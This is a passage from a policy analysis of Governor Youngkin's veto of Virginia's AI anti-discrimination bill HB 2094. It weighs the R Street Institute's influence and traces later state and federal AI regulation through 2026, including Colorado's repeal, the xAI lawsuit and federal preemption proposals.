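Kovacevich's article also drew an angry reply from Renee Ding of Arlington, who manages a fund that supports Democratic candidates. In Cardinal News (2025), she wrote that people deserve recourse when an algorithm makes a mistake, and that large corporations already have too much power over Virginians' lives. She also described the bill as narrow, covering systems that make decisions without human input.

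Her examples of high-risk decisions were jail releases and legal marriage status, which the bill would hardly have affected. She called Colorado's law a strong precedent, but it had not yet taken effect. She also wrote that the industry's cost figures "border on fraud" without saying what was wrong with them.

### Youngkin's veto

The bill reached Youngkin on March 11, and he had until the end of March 24 to act. On March 19 a spokesperson said Youngkin was "still reviewing" many of the 900 bills on his desk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). Maldonado seemed to expect a veto, and said in a radio interview that week that she was ready to reintroduce the bill the next year.

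Youngkin vetoed the bill on the last day. His statement, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), is less than a page long. His three main arguments were that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protect consumers, that the bill's "rigid framework" would most burden smaller firms and startups without large legal compliance departments, and that Virginia would lose jobs, investment and new technology, undoing the growth he said his administration had achieved.

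He also cited his Executive Order 30 of 2024 as evidence that he supports responsible governance of AI. But that order set standards for the state's executive branch and could not bind landlords or lenders. Maldonado had objected to relying on it for a different reason, saying she wanted rules "that don't expire depending on who's in office."

Andrews (2025), in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, pointed out that Youngkin could have sent the bill back with amendments. He did so with 159 other bills that session. An exemption for small firms would have answered one of his complaints, so his veto suggests that he objected to the framework itself. But on the same day he signed another of Maldonado's AI bills, HB 2124, which extends defamation law to AI-generated content and makes it a crime to use such content for fraud. R Street and ALEC Action prefer this kind of law, which punishes harmful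 acts after the fact.

Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. In a full Senate that meant 27 votes, so the 21 Democrats needed six Republicans, but only one Republican in the whole legislature had supported HB 2094. When House Democrats tried to override the veto of a minimum-wage bill on April 2, they got 50 of the 64 votes they needed (LegiPlex, 2025).

The House almost certainly never tried to override the veto of HB 2094. Schmidt reports that House Democrats challenged 13 of Youngkin's 157 vetoes that day and the Senate challenged none. VPAP says the House "sustained" the HB 2094 veto but gives no vote count, whereas the minimum-wage bill's record has both a count and the number required. Neither Schmidt nor Courthouse News' *Virginia Democrats take aim at gun control vetoes during reconvene session* (2025) mentions AI as a subject of debate. Every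 House seat was up for election in November, and the Democrats used the session to talk about guns, voting rights and wages.

### Whether R Street influenced the veto

R Street asked for a veto and got one, which by itself proves little. Its letter can be set beside the governor's statement and two of the other veto requests:

| Argument | Youngkin's statement | R Street | U.S. Chamber | ALEC Action |
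|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burden on small firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost growth or innovation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 30 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| European regulation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Competition with China | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Trump administration's AI policy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lawsuits | No | Yes | Yes | No |

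Youngkin's veto statement used the arguments that the bill's opponents shared and none of those that set R Street's letter apart. It perhaps most resembles ALEC Action's letter, but the shared reference to Youngkin's executive order isn't good evidence of influence either, because he already knew about his own order.

The R Street Institute quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off," and Youngkin similarly wrote of stifling the industry "as it is taking off." The phrase is common, and Vance had used it in a major speech in Paris, so Youngkin's staff could easily have found it elsewhere or thought of it themselves.

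Caroli, writing for CSIS, attributes the veto to "the state's Republican majority" and the movement against regulation led by the Trump administration, which leaves little role for any think tank. She is wrong about the majority, since Democrats controlled both chambers and the bill could not have passed otherwise. The governor was a Republican, though, and almost every Republican legislator opposed the bill.

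With that correction, her explanation is strong. Youngkin vetoed about one in six of the bills he acted on that session, by the count in the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Completes Action on Legislation* (2025), and a Democratic bill with a single Republican vote was an obvious candidate. He would probably have vetoed HB 2094 even if R Street had never written to him. Party doesn't fully explain the veto, since he signed Maldonado's other AI bill and a center-left industry group opposed this one. But those facts point to his views on regulation and to a broad business campaign at least as much as to R Street.

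R Street may still have played a smaller role. It made its case in January, before most of the veto requests, and Youngkin could have found its argument persuasive without including it in his one-page statement. R Street also sent copies of its letter to two of his deputy chiefs of staff and his director of legislative affairs, who were likely to have advised him on the bill. Their emails or meeting notes would be far better evidence of its influence than any comparison of wording, but none appear to be public.

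## What happened after the veto

In an analysis published soon after the veto, the R Street Institute called events in Virginia and Texas "a potentially important turning point in AI policy." Lawmakers had introduced more than 900 AI-related proposals in under three months, most of them in the states. R Street urged other governors and legislators to learn from Youngkin's veto and from Texas, where a Republican had just rewritten a similar bill. It also wanted Congress to create a national framework, "even if federal preemption proves challenging." Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

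Matthew Scherer, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disagreed. "I don't think the sands are shifting," he told Pluribus News, adding that industry had tried to create that impression. He blamed short legislative sessions and budget crises for that spring's failures and said nobody had expected strong regulation from a state like Texas. Bills he considered strong were still pending in California, Massachusetts and New York.

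R Street could be right about where the states were heading and still wrong about Virginia's part in it.

### Texas and the other states

Capriglione introduced his new Texas bill, HB 149, ten days before the veto, so Virginia's decision did not prompt it. His first version had borrowed from Colorado's law. The replacement dealt mainly with state government's own use of AI, and with systems that discriminate by political viewpoint or incite crime. Governor Greg Abbott signed an amended HB 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids companies to build or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. For example, a Texas landlord whose scoring tool rejects one group more often than others violates this law only if he intended that result.

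R Street reasonably treats the two events as one trend, but the dates fit a shared cause better than influence from Virginia. Both events followed President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and Vance's speech in Paris, and businesses had strongly opposed both bills.

Legislators in 16 other states had introduced algorithmic discrimination bills in 2025, according to a MultiState count reported by Pluribus News. The bills in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont were already dead, or appeared to be, when Pluribus News reported the veto. R Street still listed New Mexico's bill as pending.

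Connecticut is a better test because Maroney's new bill was still pending there. It did not become law in 2025 either, but Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, was already threatening to veto it in March, and Maroney's earlier bill had failed before HB 2094 existed.

Connecticut then passed a different kind of law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes the law of June 2, 2026, which covers automated employment decisions, companion chatbots, advanced AI models and synthetic content. Since October 1, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated system. Employers must also say in layoff notices whether AI played a part. More detailed disclosure duties for automated employment tools begin in October 2027. R Street would have little reason to object to the rule on discrimination claims, because it makes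 existing discrimination law easier to apply to an algorithm.

No other state had copied Colorado's broad model by mid-2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) found that most state AI laws still dealt with one sector or one use, and it put California and New York in that group. So two of Scherer's three hopes had not come true by then.

California, however, regulated automated decisions through rules under its existing privacy law rather than a new bill. The rules take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). According to Morrison Foerster, they let people opt out of automated decision-making and ask how a company uses it, whatever the result.

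California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the developers of the most capable AI models. California's, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* Unlike HB 2094, which was about unfair rejections, these laws are about dangerous models and place no duties on landlords or lenders. But they make it hard to read "turning point" as a general retreat by the states.

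### Pressure from Washington

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. This would have given R Street more than the veto had, and Thierer spoke in favor of a pause at a House subcommittee hearing that May. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Addicting Info attributes this to objections from both parties, and from Republican governors, about child safety and states' rights.

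President Trump tried another way on December 11, 2025, with an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, point out that the order criticizes Colorado's law by name but does not itself preempt any state law. A president cannot cancel a state statute by decree. The order relies on indirect means:

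- a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws
- a Commerce Department review to identify "onerous" state laws
- the possible loss of some federal broadband money for states that have such laws
- a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs"
- a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state ones

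### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's delay and repeal of its 2024 AI law are the strongest evidence for R Street's prediction. R Street had called the law "fundamentally flawed" and a bad model for other states in its analysis of the veto. In August 2025, legislators who could not agree on how to fix the law postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Thierer described lawmakers "scrambling to fix their own mistakes" in *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the law before any company had to comply with it.

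The new law has no duty of reasonable care, risk program or impact assessment. It does keep notices, explanations and human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) and Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) set out its terms, which compare with the vetoed Virginia bill like this:

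| | HB 2094 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| How much the AI output must matter | It is the principal basis of the decision | It is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk program and impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Notice that AI is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, AI's part and data sources, but only if the decision used data from beyond the consumer | What was decided and AI's role, within 30 days, with instructions for learning more |
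| Human review | Where technically reasonable and practicable | Where commercially reasonable |
| Worse prices or terms | Only if they amounted to a refusal | If they are likely to limit access materially |
| Job applicants | Probably covered | Covered |
| Time to fix a violation | 45 days, if the attorney general allowed it | 60 days if a fix is possible, until 2030, with no right to it for knowing or repeated violations |
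| Private suits under the law | No | No |

Colorado's replacement law requires less paperwork than HB 2094 would have, but it covers more decisions. HB 2094 would probably not have applied to a landlord whose employee weighs each applicant's software-generated score alongside other records. Colorado requires that landlord to tell the applicant about the software if the score really affects the outcome. Colorado's law also protects people applying from out of state, which HB 2094 would not have done.

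Colorado's new law is close to the short law on notice and reasons that R Street's principle of filling gaps in existing law would allow. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both this law and the original, wanted a much stronger one. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, quotes him telling a committee that his new bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements."

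Business groups have also continued to object. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to allow at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. He also complained, as the Chamber had in Virginia, that the state had published no figures on compliance costs.

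### Why Colorado changed course

Polis had doubts about Colorado's 2024 law from the day he signed it, ten months before Youngkin's veto. R Street's analysis quotes his warning about a "complex compliance regime" and his call for Congress to preempt such laws. According to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, five other leading Colorado Democrats voiced similar concerns, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have had to enforce the law. A state task force tried to settle the disputes but gave up in January 2025, while HB 2094 was still in committee.

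Industry also pushed hard, and Rodriguez said the money spent on the issue could have built a new wing on the state capitol. On the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation, Polis set up the work group that drafted the replacement, but consumer advocates also sat on the group and some testified for the replacement.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 law on April 9, 2026. Its complaint, xAI (2026), argues that the law violates the First Amendment by making developers change what their systems say. The Justice Department joined the suit with a different argument, that forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

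The suit came too late to explain what SB 26-189 contains. The work group had published its draft on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, and Woodruff found the bill virtually identical to the draft except for the companies' right to fix violations. LexBlog (2026) similarly names business pressure and the work group as the main causes and says the federal stance and the litigation sped up the final stage. That seems right, although Trump's December order came before the draft and may have influenced it. Rodriguez said the new bill reflected the administration's decision to change direction.

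Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also notes that the European Union agreed to delay its AI Act. The delay complicates the case for copying Europe, but EU bodies agreed to it in May 2026, two months after Colorado's draft appeared.

Davis Polk's timeline and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the background do not mention Virginia's veto, and Rodriguez did not bring it up in the remarks Woodruff reports. The veto may have helped indirectly, because Colorado's business lobby would have found it harder to present the state as an outlier if Virginia had adopted a similar law. But that is a guess, and Colorado had enough reasons of its own.

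### The lawsuit's unfinished business

xAI's case is still alive even though Colorado has repealed the law it attacked. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between the parties that stops Weiser from enforcing the 2024 law or any replacement passed in the same session. It protects companies from investigation for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

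Lawyers have disagreed about xAI's deadline for making that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at June 11, 2026, 28 days after Polis signed the replacement. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) and Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the 28 days run from the adoption of final rules. The second reading fits later events better, since Mills reported in October that enforcement was still on hold.

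Weiser's office held its hearing on the rules on October 26 and must adopt them before SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. If the agreement stands, companies' duties will begin on that date, but nobody will be able to enforce them yet.

State AI laws also face a threat from the FTC, whose proposed policy statement (2026) described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) warns that this could include the state's narrower replacement, SB 26-189. The argument looks weaker against that law, because telling an applicant that software scored her does not require anyone to change the score.

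### Virginia under Governor Spanberger

Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in November 2025, with Abigail Spanberger as governor, and Maldonado had promised to try again. Virginia should therefore have been the easiest state in which to pass a bill like HB 2094.

In a November 14 interview with the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025), Maldonado said she would bring back HB 2094 in a version limited to health care, possibly with impact assessments. She said she had changed her approach because of federal threats to block state AI laws. She was also cautious about letting individuals sue, and recalled that Democrats had lost power in Virginia after passing a lot of legislation quickly.

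Most of the AI bills introduced in 2026 failed or were carried over to 2027, as VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reports. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, required that the bills not conflict with Virginia's consumer data protection law, not cost the state much unless the budget covered it, and not put federal broadband money at risk.

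The third test was the biggest obstacle for the bills. Virginia's share of the federal broadband program was close to $1.5 billion, and Hayes believed that Trump's order endangered more than $800 million of it. His committee postponed Maldonado's bill on companion chatbots and a bill by Senator Saddam Salim on health insurers' use of AI. Salim's bill would have required insurers to show how they used AI to manage claims and barred them from relying on it alone for decisions. Of the bills the committee considered, it was probably the closest equivalent to HB 2094 for health care. Neither VPM News nor Cardinal News (2026) mentions Maldonado's own version in its coverage of the session.

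Maldonado had thought her chatbot bill was safe because the order let states regulate child safety. Then the White House warned Utah, a Republican state, about a bill on the same subject. Salim at first said the worries about funding were real, but later told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly.

That argument has some merit. Hayes also thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and said it was "not always the greatest thing to be first," views R Street would share. But he had voted for HB 2094 with the rest of his party a year earlier, when there was no such threat to the state's money. Spanberger's office also said it was taking the broadband funds into account. The fear of losing those funds explains the change far better than a veto by a governor who had left office.

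Without the veto, HB 2094 would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, so legislators would have spent the session deciding whether to defend an existing law against the same threat. Colorado's example suggests they would have delayed or narrowed it.

Thierer had preferred the AI fraud programs in HB 2411 to HB 2094. In 2026 the legislature unanimously passed a bill making the attorney general's consumer division responsible for such programs, according to Cardinal News. Legislators also unanimously backed an AI safety advisory board and a study of AI policies at the state's colleges. Cardinal News's list of passed measures includes no obvious successor to HB 2554, the labeling bill Thierer also mentioned.

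The fraud bill's success is weak evidence of R Street's influence, because the bill cost businesses almost nothing and nobody in either party wants to be seen defending fraud.

### Federal preemption by December 2026

Congress has still not passed the national framework that R Street asked for. The most developed proposal is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that at least one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

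That wording would most clearly affect the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, and it might also affect the duties that HB 2094 would have put on developers. But a landlord who buys a scoring tool is using AI, not developing it, so a state could perhaps still require the landlord to tell applicants about it. On that reading, Congress could preempt a good deal of state AI law and still let states impose most of the burden on small businesses that R Street complained about in HB 2094.

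The SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would revive one part of HB 2094. Cardinal News reports that it would require companies to disclose their use of AI "for consequential decision making." Representative Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, is a co-sponsor.

EPIC, which had welcomed the Virginia veto because it wanted a stronger bill, now defends the states' right to pass one. It has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicted that the patchwork of state laws would continue but that the new Congress might agree on a federal standard.
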